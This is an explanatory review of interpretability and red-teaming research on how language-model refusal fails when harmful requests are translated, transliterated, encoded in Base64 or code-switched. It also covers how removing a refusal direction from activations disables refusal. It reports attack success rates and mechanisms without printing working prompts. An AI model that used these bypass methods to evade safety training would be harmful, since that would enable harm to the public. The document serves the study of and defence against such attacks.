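# Where in a language model refusal and harm detection should sit to survive changes of language, encoding and format

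## What it means for safety behaviour to sit at a certain depth

A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Companies that turn such a model into a chat assistant add safety training, which teaches it to decline requests for help with violence, fraud, weapons and similar harms. Researchers call this behaviour refusal, and they call an input that gets around it a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks use arguments or give the model a role to play. Others keep the same request and change only its surface form (its language, script, encoding or format).

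The same request for help with a serious crime can reach a model in plain English, in Swahili, in a cipher that swaps each letter for another, or inside a short computer program. Someone who knew Swahili, the key to the cipher and a little programming would recognise the request in all four forms and refuse it each time, but a model may refuse the English version and answer one of the others.

To refuse all four, the model must do four things. It must recover the meaning from Swahili words, scrambled letters or lines of code. It must detect harm in that meaning. It must separately decide to refuse, because a model can detect that a request is dangerous and still help. And it must write the refusal, even where the rest of the input calls for another kind of output, such as more code. A network may not divide the work this way, but the division still matters for repairs, because teaching a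 model to refuse in Swahili does little good if it cannot read Swahili.

A failure at any of these jobs produces the same visible result, a missing refusal. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) gave ten open models 200 harmful requests, once in Arabic script and once in Arabizi, the informal spelling of Arabic in Latin letters and digits. The average refusal rate fell from 93.2% in Arabic script to 25.4% in Arabizi. But about 64% of the Arabizi responses were about something else, and 5% addressed the request. A benchmark that counts only refusals would therefore be wrong to count most of that drop as successful jailbreaks.

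Failure to read the requests does not fully explain this. Bin Safi showed the models an Arabizi request beside four candidate meanings and measured which one they favoured, without letting them write a reply. One model, Qwen3-4B, favoured the right meaning in 78.5% of trials, where guessing would give 25%. Yet it refused only 5% of the Arabizi requests, compared with 94% of the Arabic ones. When models had to convert a request into its usual script and then answer their own conversion, refusal rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and surface form. So the models could recover the meaning when the task required it, but often did not in ordinary use. Bin Safi grants that the multiple-choice test may not measure the same internal information that drives refusal. The largest model in the set, with 27 billion parameters, also gave the most on-topic answers in Arabizi (14%), so the mostly harmless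 outcome may not last as models read better.

A model can detect harm without deciding to refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) compares 14 unsafe clinical requests that a medical model refused with 6 that it complied with, using a method that puts the model's internal states into words. Safety concerns appeared in both groups. Refusal language appeared in only 5 of the 14 refused cases while the model was still reading, but in all 14 once it was answering. It never appeared in the other 6. The sample is small, but the presence of refusal language at the answering stage matched the outcome in all 20 cases.

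### Layers and the residual stream

Where in the network could each job happen? Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's own vector and those of the tokens before it, and adds the result to what was already there:

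h(new) = h(old) + f(h of this token and of all earlier tokens)

A token's residual stream is the running sum it carries through the network, and an activation is the value of that sum at a given layer. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the activation into probabilities for the next token.

Because each layer adds its output to the vector, what an early layer contributes can stay available to every later one. The vector also has the same number of entries throughout, which lets researchers compare activations across layers or copy them from one run of the model into another. A layer's depth is its position between input and output. Layer 16 of a 32-layer model, for example, is at 50% depth. Models have different numbers of layers (Bin Safi's ten have between 26 and 62), so the percentage is the only way to compare depth across them, though a rough one.

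### Form-specific ends and a shared middle

Researchers usually describe a multilingual model as having three phases. Early layers process the input's particular surface form, middle layers work on meaning in a space that many forms share, and late layers turn the result back into a particular language or format.

Much of this picture comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which tested Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was 89.7% English, on simple tasks such as translating a French word into Chinese. The paper used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the activation at a middle layer to see which token the model would predict from it. In the 80-layer version, no token stood out in layers 1 to 40. The English version of the correct word ranked highest in layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese version did so only in layers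 71 to 80. Wendler and colleagues thought it more likely that the middle layers hold concepts, which lie nearer to English words because English dominated the training, than that the model translates into English and back.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extended the claim beyond translation. They proposed that a model places inputs with similar meanings near one another in a shared space, whatever kind of data they come from. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region integrates information from the separate senses. They measured the similarity between activations for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, then subtracted the similarity between unrelated sentences. The difference was largest in the middle layers, even in BLOOM, a model with no dominant training language. In a model trained mostly on Chinese, the middle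 layers favoured Chinese while it read English. Arithmetic, images and sounds gave related results. At the commas of a Python list, Llama-2's middle layers favoured the English word "and" before the last layers predicted the next piece of code.

Wu and colleagues also intervened on the activations, because the similarity could be a by-product that the model never uses. Adding the difference between the activations for the English words "Good" and "Bad" shifted the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text about as well as using words from those languages did. This is evidence that later layers use the shared space.

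Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the activation of the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they also copied it from a good run on a different sentence. If both copies have the same effect, the activation supplies something general, such as the output language, but if only the matching copy helps, it supplies content. In all three models tested, a default towards English came first, content one layer later, and the final choice among closely related target languages much later.

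| Model | Layers | English default | Content | Target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | layer 16 (47%) | layer 17 (50%) | layer 24 (71%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | layer 18 (56%) | layer 19 (59%) | layer 28 (88%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | layer 13 (41%) | layer 14 (44%) | layer 24 (75%) |

In a reading-comprehension test on Gemma, accuracy with the matching copy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with a copy from another item stayed near chance. These depths are for the last token, and other tokens may hold the content at earlier layers. The models also had no chat or safety training, so the table shows where content and language sit but not where refusal does.

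Layers that share representations across languages can still encode which language a sentence is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a classifier to name the language of a sentence from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a small 16-layer model. Across some 200 languages, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer. Parallel sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French also formed separate clusters at layer 8, halfway through the model. This is one small model, and the result does not contradict Wu and colleagues, who measured whether translations lie closer together than unrelated sentences do. It does rule out the stronger claim that the middle layers discard the surface form.

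If harm detection uses the shared representation in the middle layers, a model that learned it in English should also detect harm in any language, encoding or format that the early layers can convert to that representation. If it relies instead on cues specific to English, such as particular words, each new form needs its own training. Some researchers look for a semantic bottleneck, a middle layer where activations group by meaning more than by language, because they see it as the natural place to anchor safety training.

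### Finding a direction and testing it

Saying that harm detection "sits" at 50% depth can mean that a researcher can decode it from the activations there, or that changing those activations changes what the model does. Which of these a researcher can establish depends on the tool.

Most of them start from a subtraction called difference-in-means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations of each set at one layer and one token position, and subtract:

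r = (mean activation, harmful) − (mean activation, harmless)

This example uses two dimensions to show the arithmetic, though real activations have thousands. Let two harmful prompts have activations (5, 2) and (3, 4), with mean (4, 3), and two harmless prompts (2, −2) and (0, 0), with mean (1, −1). Then r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the same direction with length 1 is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest one here takes the dot product of an activation with r̂ and compares the result with a cut-off. The harmful prompts score 4.6 and 5.0 and the harmless ones −0.4 and 0, so a cut-off halfway between the two averages, at 2.3, separates them. A harmful prompt in an unfamiliar language with activation (2, 1) would score 2.0. The probe would miss it, although it scores well above both harmless prompts and a lower cut-off would catch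 it. A missed detection can therefore come from a badly placed cut-off as well as from an absent signal.

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding r to the harmless (2, −2) gives (5, 2), exactly where a harmful prompt stood, and if the model now refuses a harmless request, the direction is enough to cause refusal. Ablation removes a direction:

h(new) = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

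For (5, 2) this gives (2.24, −1.68), which scores zero along r̂ and is otherwise unchanged. If refusals disappear, they depended on that direction.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this recipe to 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and each token of the fixed template that follows the user's request, averaging over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and kept the candidate with the best effect on behaviour. Ablating this direction sharply cut refusal on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga. These results are the standard evidence for a refusal direction, meaning one that raises or lowers refusal when researchers add or remove it. They provide limited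 evidence about depth. The researchers added the direction at one layer, which shows that a signal there is enough to set off refusal, but they ablated it at every layer and token at once, so the ablation cannot show which of them mattered.

On ordinary English prompts, chat models refuse nearly everything harmful and almost nothing harmless, so the average difference between the two sets mixes harm detection with refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead sorts prompts by whether the model refused them, which tracks the behaviour more closely but still mixes the two wherever they coincide. Reading at different tokens helps separate them. According to *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction where the model processes the request and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens after it, and some jailbreaks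 suppressed refusal while the internal sign of harm survived. The harm axis is the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, read where the model processes the prompt, and it may not align with the refusal direction.

A single direction also does not account for all refusal behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, and that other components of refusal remain after ablation. Whether a direction computed from English prompts also governs refusal in other languages is a separate question.

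Of these tools, the probe is the easiest to over-interpret, because it shows that information is present in the activations but not whether the model uses it. Qian and Scherrer found that at layers 24 and 25 of Gemma, a small set of internal features captured over 90% of the difference between closely related target languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish. Yet changing those features at the last token did not switch the output language, and even copying over the whole activation switched it in only 6 to 7% of cases. A monitor could have read the target language at that token, even though intervening there rarely changed it.

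Intervening at different depths can also show where a signal gets lost. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found that steering a model towards a compliant persona suppressed refusal. Adding the refusal direction back at an early layer did not restore refusal, but adding it back at late layers did, as did removing the persona direction at layers 20 to 22. The model probably still computed the refusal signal, but something late in the network kept it from reaching the output. In a Llama model, 42% of outputs bypassed refusal and 56% were degenerate text, so suppressing refusal did not always produce a harmful answer.

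### Abilities that travel further than refusal

Refusal can fail when a request is put into a new surface form. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual explanation, which it named mismatched generalization: "safety training fails to generalize to a domain for which capabilities exist". General training covers far more text, and far stranger text, than safety training does, so a model learns to read and follow instructions in forms that its refusal training never covered.

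Their example was Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. On 32 harmful prompts, with request and answer both in Base64, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer 34% of the time, against 3% for the same prompts in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave on-topic answers to only 3% of the Base64 prompts, but 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it could not follow the encoding. GPT-4 was more vulnerable in Base64 because it had learned to read it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they guard, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag harmful text written in it. A detector on the model's own middle layers would have an advantage here, because it could use whatever the model has already decoded.

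Mismatched generalization is a claim about training and behaviour, and Wei and colleagues could not examine the internals of the closed models they worked with. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) examined a similar problem inside models, using arithmetic, with no safety training involved. They gave 13 models 2,000 sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each model, they estimated how much every internal unit contributed to its answers, and called the top 1% of units for sums in digits the numeric circuit. They then measured how much the model used the same units for sums in words.

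Overlap with the numeric circuit was greatest in English, then Spanish, then Italian, the same order as accuracy. Models with more overlap in English also did better in English (a correlation of 0.75), but the link was weaker in Spanish and not statistically significant in Italian. On single problems, a model that barely engaged the numeric circuit was almost always wrong, while greater engagement made a correct answer more likely but far from certain. In a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the degree of engagement predicted correct answers at least as well as probes trained to predict them.

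If refusal works in a similar way, the absence of a harm signal for a Swahili request should be a good predictor that the model won't refuse, but the signal's presence should be a much weaker predictor that it will. The six clinical requests that a medical model complied with despite identifying safety concerns fit that pattern. The parallel with arithmetic is limited because failures to refuse vary more than wrong sums do, since a model may help, change the subject or produce nonsense.

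## Harmful requests translated into low-resource languages

Translation changes only the language of a request, and anyone can do it with a free online tool. In 2023, two research groups showed that models could fail to refuse harmful requests translated into low-resource languages, which have little text and few tools available for training models.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful English instructions, into twelve languages. They sent each version to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English, and sorted them by hand into on-topic answers, refusals and unclear replies. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to about 1% of the instructions in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. The paper's headline figure of 79% is higher because it counts an instruction as a success if GPT-4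 answered it in any of four low-resource languages.

GPT-4 refused only 5% of the requests in Hmong and 18% of those in Guarani, the other two languages in that group, but about two-thirds of its replies in each were unclear. Often it just named the language or translated the request into English. Sometimes it misread a word, such as taking a "script" for hacking to be a theatre script. GPT-4 refused nearly all the same requests in Base64, the encoding that had worked for Wei and colleagues earlier that year. Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added protection against known attacks. If so, the protection for Base64 had not extended to other surface forms.

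*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts that native speakers translated from English into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the prompts in English and to an average of 10.2% in the low-resource languages. For ChatGPT, a weaker model, the rates were 0.6% and 14.9%. These rates are far below those for Zulu mainly because the two research groups classed different languages as low-resource. Both groups tested Bengali on the same version of GPT-4 and found almost the same rate (13.3% and 12.7%).

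The amount of text available in a language is only a rough guide to risk. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the Swahili prompts but 18.1% of the Thai ones, although Thai has more text online. Language mattered much less when Deng and colleagues added a published role-play jailbreak in English, with unsafe rates of 72% in English and between 71% and 83% in the other nine languages. Translating the jailbreak as well cut the average unsafe rate from 81% to 59%, and the rate fell most in the low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT understood the jailbreak less well in those languages.

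### Rates since 2023

Translation alone now rarely jailbreaks the commercial models that researchers have tested. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven of them with 47 MultiJail prompts in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. They compare this with a 2023 rate of 83% in Swahili, but that was for ChatGPT with a role-play jailbreak added. Without the role-play the rate was 7.9%, so the Swahili results are weak evidence of progress. The drop from GPT-4's 53% in Zulu is stronger evidence, though the prompts and models differ.

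Open models still give unsafe answers at widely different rates across languages. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in five of those languages to 200 plain requests from HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts.

| Model | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
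|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5 | 24.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 42.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | 6.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 20.0 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |

Researchers who study the internals of models need models with open weights, and they often choose ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their findings may explain a failure that larger commercial models mostly no longer have.

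*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel et al., 2026) tested newer commercial models on MultiJail. Averaged over ten languages, the rates of unsafe responses were 2.3 to 4.4% for Claude models, about 3% for DeepSeek, 4.2 to 6.6% for GPT models, 3.5 to 11.8% for Gemini and 5.3 to 28.1% for Grok. Most of the models tested were small, cheap versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so these rates do not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

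Results look much worse in *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a recent benchmark for West African languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, but 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. This design cannot show that language caused the drop. The benchmark had only 14 prompts per language, and the English prompts were blunt while many of the others were framed as folklore, history or role-play. The software also recognised refusals mainly by English phrases, so it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance.

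### Defences in ten languages

The first of two defences Atil and colleagues tried was a prompt asking the model to check its own answer for harm. Against a jailbreak that rewrites requests as logical formulas, it cut GPT-4o's unsafe answers by 67 to 94%, depending on the language. Its effects on Qwen2.5-7B were mixed even for plain requests, with the unsafe rate falling from 17% to 3% in Swahili but rising from 11.5% to 27.5% in English. The defence only works if the model can follow the extra instruction, which probably explains why it helped the stronger models more. Conditions with higher unsafe rates without the prompt also tended to have higher rates with it (a correlation of 0.88).

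The second defence was a separate classifier that reads the finished response. Atil and colleagues trained it on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to plain requests. The best versions reached an F1 score of 0.89 on other answers from that model, but only 0.68 on other models' answers to plain requests. They scored 0.87 to 0.89 on responses to jailbreaks, though more of those responses were unsafe, which tends to raise F1. The language the classifier handled worst varied with its design.

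Jailbreaks often worked better in languages the model knew well. Rewriting requests as logic raised Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe rate from 11.5% to 80% in English but lowered it from 17% to 12% in Swahili. Atil and colleagues suggest that a model must be proficient in a language to interpret such a request. One exception was a different jailbreak that gave Sonnet 4 an unsafe rate of 0% in English and 47.5% in Swahili.

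### Four causes behind one attack success rate

To separate the reasons for a missing refusal, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. Their "students" were 61 model configurations: 16 commercial models, most of them run at several settings for how random the replies are. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages, ten times over, for 1.9 million responses in all. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and Zhang and colleagues reduced the grades to safe or unsafe. The core of their model is

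P(safe) = σ(θ − β − γ − τ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- θ is the model's general safety robustness.
- β is the difficulty of the prompt, meaning how hard it is to respond to safely in English.
- γ is the difficulty that a language adds to every prompt.
- τ is the cross-lingual gap, the extra difficulty of one particular prompt in one particular language.

The full formula also adjusts each model's robustness for each language and accounts for how sharply each prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones. In English, γ and τ are zero by definition.

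Suppose a test in Swahili gives an attack success rate of 27%. Each row of this invented example produces that number.

| Cause | θ | β | γ | τ | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| Hard prompts | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| Hard language | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12% | 27% |
| One bad prompt in five | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 on one prompt, 0 on four | 12% | 27% |

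In the last row, the model gives unsafe answers 88% of the time on one prompt and 12% on the other four, which averages 27%. Testing the same prompts in English shows whether the problem is specific to Swahili or comes from a weak model or hard prompts. Testing other models on the same prompts shows whether the cause is the model or the prompts, and looking at each prompt separately shows whether the problem affects Swahili in general or only a few requests.

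Even this much data can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from every Swahili τ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also pulled the other values of τ towards zero unless there was strong evidence against this in the data.

For θ, they found that a model that refuses one kind of harm usually refuses the others. One dimension accounted for 7.4 times as much of the variation between models as the next. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.3, just above their cut-off of 3. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted similar statistical models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors, including refusal strictness and truthfulness.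 The findings are compatible if refusal has roughly one dimension and safety as a whole has more.

The share of safe responses varied with the kind of harm. It was 97.8% for prompts that asked for private personal information and 86.5% for prompts about child abuse. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as mostly or entirely benign, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A helpful answer to such a prompt may be appropriate.

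The overall effect of language, γ, was at most about 0.7 in size, and models differed in which languages were least safe. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok only looked safer in low-resource languages because it failed to understand them, but correcting for visible incomprehension changed the rates by less than one percentage point. They do not know why the pattern reverses. They call γ "language processing difficulty", but they inferred it from safe and unsafe responses and did not test comprehension. It therefore cannot show whether a model misunderstands a prompt or understands it and fails to refuse.

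Individual prompts could have much larger effects, with τ reaching 8.56 for a request about hot-wiring a car in Swahili. High values clustered in prompts about theft, weapons and other physical harms. In Javanese, 44% of prompts were harder than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17 to 27% in the other languages. Leaving τ out of the model lowered its AUC on held-out responses from 0.94 to 0.89, where AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random safe response above a random unsafe one.

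Some of the extreme cases were translation errors. In Bengali, the hot-wiring prompt became a question about how to warm a car, so a model could fail the test by answering a harmless question. Native speakers found noticeable or serious problems in 11% of the 945 translations they checked, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Of 30 extreme cases with perfect translations, 12 involved ideas that the native speakers judged foreign to their culture or less threatening in it. The ranking of extreme prompts also changed when Zhang and colleagues replaced English with another reference language, so a high τ is better used to pick prompts for inspection than to diagnose what is wrong with them.

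### Separating script from language

Comparing Hindi in its own script with Hindi in Latin letters isolates the effect of script, because the language stays the same. *Minionese* makes this kind of comparison with 385 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one of similar wording, in 18 languages including English. Besides plain translation, the benchmark uses transliteration (writing the translation in another script), code-switching (translating only the words that make the prompt harmful) and round-trip translation (into the language, back to English, then into the language again). The researchers tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

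| Share of harmful prompts not refused | Plain translation | Round-trip translation | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 48% | 99% |
| Korean, Aya-Expanse-8B | 14% | 51% | 98% |

Refusal in these models clearly depends on script even when the language stays the same. But the figures count every response that was not a refusal, and the filter for incoherent responses checked their language and length, not whether they addressed the request. In Bin Safi's test of Arabic in Latin letters, most responses were unrelated to the request, and the same may be true here.

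*Minionese* also reports that transliteration rates fell almost to zero for French, Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba, and concludes that script matters more than the amount of training text. The Yoruba result is odd because Yoruba already uses Latin letters. Transliteration should change little, yet on Qwen2.5-7B the rate fell from 75% in plain translation to 0%. The evidence that script matters is much stronger for languages normally written in other scripts.

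Code-switching worked as an attack in every group of languages. When only the harmful words were in Yoruba, Llama failed to refuse 82% of prompts and Aya 62%. The researchers think the mixture disrupts how a model identifies the language, but they tested the models' internals only on plain translations. A simpler explanation is that the model cannot read the few Yoruba words and answers the harmless English around them.

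### Which step failed

If a model gives a detailed harmful answer to a request in Zulu, it has understood the request, so the failure must come later, in harm detection or refusal. An off-topic reply suggests that the model did not understand the request but does not prove it, as Bin Safi's multiple-choice test showed. A model's replies can therefore rule out some explanations, but they cannot show which layer failed.

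Training on more Guarani text would help a model that misreads Guarani, but if its refusal training does not keep up, it could start giving harmful answers where it now gives unclear ones. Marx and Dunaiski saw a possible case of this in longer conversations that led models step by step towards harm. With machine translation, 49% of the attacks in Zulu succeeded, and many replies were irrelevant or nonsensical. The success rate rose to 62% when native speakers improved the wording and carried on the conversation themselves. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the rise to the better language. However, the rate also rose in English, which needed no translation, from 73% to 88%, so some of the gain probably came from people adapting to the replies.

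If a model understands Zulu but does not refuse harmful requests in it, it needs either safety training that extends to Zulu or a stronger link between harm detection and refusal. Researchers have to examine the model's internal activations to tell which. *Minionese* trained a separate probe for each language and layer, on plain translations, to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. For Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the probes did this well from the early layers onward (an AUC of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing), even where the models often failed to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell close to guessing in the late layers. The researchers conclude that the first group mostly needs a better link from harm detection to refusal, while the lowest-resource languages need better harm detection.

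The first half of that diagnosis is less certain than the scores make it seem. The harmful and harmless prompts differ in only a few words, so a probe trained on Swahili can learn those words rather than a general signal of harm. The high scores in the early layers, before the model has processed much of the meaning, are consistent with that explanation. The directions that separated harmful from harmless prompts also differed between languages. They were 40 to 65 degrees from the English directions in the best-resourced languages and almost at right angles to them in the lowest-resource ones. A probe can therefore detect harm in Swahili along a direction that the model's refusal mechanism does not use.

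## One refusal direction tested across languages

If a model refuses in German by the same internal mechanism as in English, removing its English refusal direction should also stop it refusing in German. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tests this in 14 languages. Removal is a causal test because it changes only the activations, not the prompt or the model's weights.

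Their dataset, PolyRefuse, combines the English prompts that Arditi and colleagues used with machine translations of them into 13 other languages. They used the same method to find a refusal direction in each source language, and tested each one on 572 harmful prompts per language.

Before averaging, the researchers dropped harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse. They judged this by the probability that the reply would open with a typical refusal word, such as "I" in English or "Ich" in German. This filter leaves few prompts in languages where the model rarely refuses, so the method is better suited to languages where it usually does.

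A classifier called WildGuard then judged whether each reply, translated back into English, was a refusal. The compliance rates can include harmless replies. In one Korean example, Gemma agreed to write a campaign shaming overweight people, but the campaign it wrote had a positive message. The table gives compliance rates before any intervention for six of the languages.

| Compliance with harmful prompts (%) | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
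|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. They apply the term loosely, since they flag compliance above 10% as a concern but count Thai as aligned even in Qwen, where compliance exceeds that level. Yoruba is the clear exception in all three models.

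### Removing and adding the direction

Removing the refusal direction computed from English prompts, at every layer and token, sharply raised compliance with harmful prompts in all the safety-aligned languages, in models from four families. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, bringing compliance close to 90% or higher in the other aligned languages. Removing the English direction even raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba, from 57% to 87%. The direction computed from Yoruba prompts had little effect on most other languages. It worked best in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba.

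Removing any large component might break refusal simply by damaging the model, so Wang and colleagues ran a control on Llama. Removing the English refusal direction cut refusal from 99% to 2%, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.5% to 68.0%. Removing each of two difference-in-means vectors from other layers or token positions lowered MMLU accuracy more but left refusal at 100% and 55%.

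The size of the effect still varies between languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested publicly available Llama models from which others had already removed the refusal direction. Across 12 European languages, the modified 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 59% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. The modified model's rate was 79% in Polish and 26% in German. This measure is stricter than WildGuard's because a reply has to be harmful to count. The modified model may also differ from the ordinary one in other ways.

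Wang and colleagues also added directions from English, German and Thai at a single layer. Compliance in Gemma fell to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba the English direction only lowered it from 58% to 28%. They tested only harmful prompts, so the results show that adding the direction triggers refusal in many languages, but not that it makes the model better at deciding when to refuse.

### Why a shared direction does not guarantee refusal

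Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions are nearly parallel across languages, so removing one removes the others. Yet Llama refuses nearly all harmful prompts in English and few in Yoruba. Their explanation is that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together in the model's representations outside English, so a harmful prompt in another language may not produce a strong enough signal to trigger refusal.

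The refusal directions for different languages were most similar in the middle of each network, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. Similarity peaked around layer 12 of 32 in Llama (38% depth), layers 15 to 19 of 28 in Qwen (54 to 68%) and layers 19 to 23 of 42 in Gemma (45 to 55%).

The evidence for the second part is weaker. Wang and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the other one. In Llama it was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. German scored lowest, yet Llama complied with 3.5% of harmful prompts in German and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's higher score to its harmful prompts forming a compact cluster. They may be right, but then the score can't explain why refusal fails in some languages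 and not others.

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues supports their account better. Harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the harmful prompts they refused and the harmless ones. The researchers used the average difference between the answered and refused harmful prompts to move individual prompts. Moving answered prompts towards the refused ones cut compliance from 100% to between 0 and 25%, depending on the model and language. Moving refused prompts the opposite way raised compliance from 0% to between 20 and 100%.

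Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same three models. Average refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in ten high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They then computed one refusal direction from the ten high-resource languages together and removed it at one layer at a time. Refusal collapsed only when they removed it in a middle band of layers, with the largest effect at layer 15 in Qwen (54% depth), layer 20 in Gemma (48%) and layer 10 in Llama (31%).

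Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still scored higher along this direction than harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 for most languages and well above chance even in the worst cases. But they scored lower than harmful prompts in high-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses, like the invented prompt that scored 2.0 against a cut-off of 2.3. Adding the direction restored many refusals. Low-resource languages needed more of it, and even then the model did not refuse some prompts. These results suggest that where harmful prompts fall relative to the model's threshold matters at least as much as how well they separate from harmless ones.

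### High baselines that look like transfer

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse, so nobody could tell whether its behaviour was typical of such languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian), and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

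Such high starting points make the results of removal hard to read. If compliance in Tajik is 92% afterwards, the direction may seem to have transferred perfectly when it has done nothing. Ivanova therefore calculated a normalized effect from the compliance rates before and after removal:

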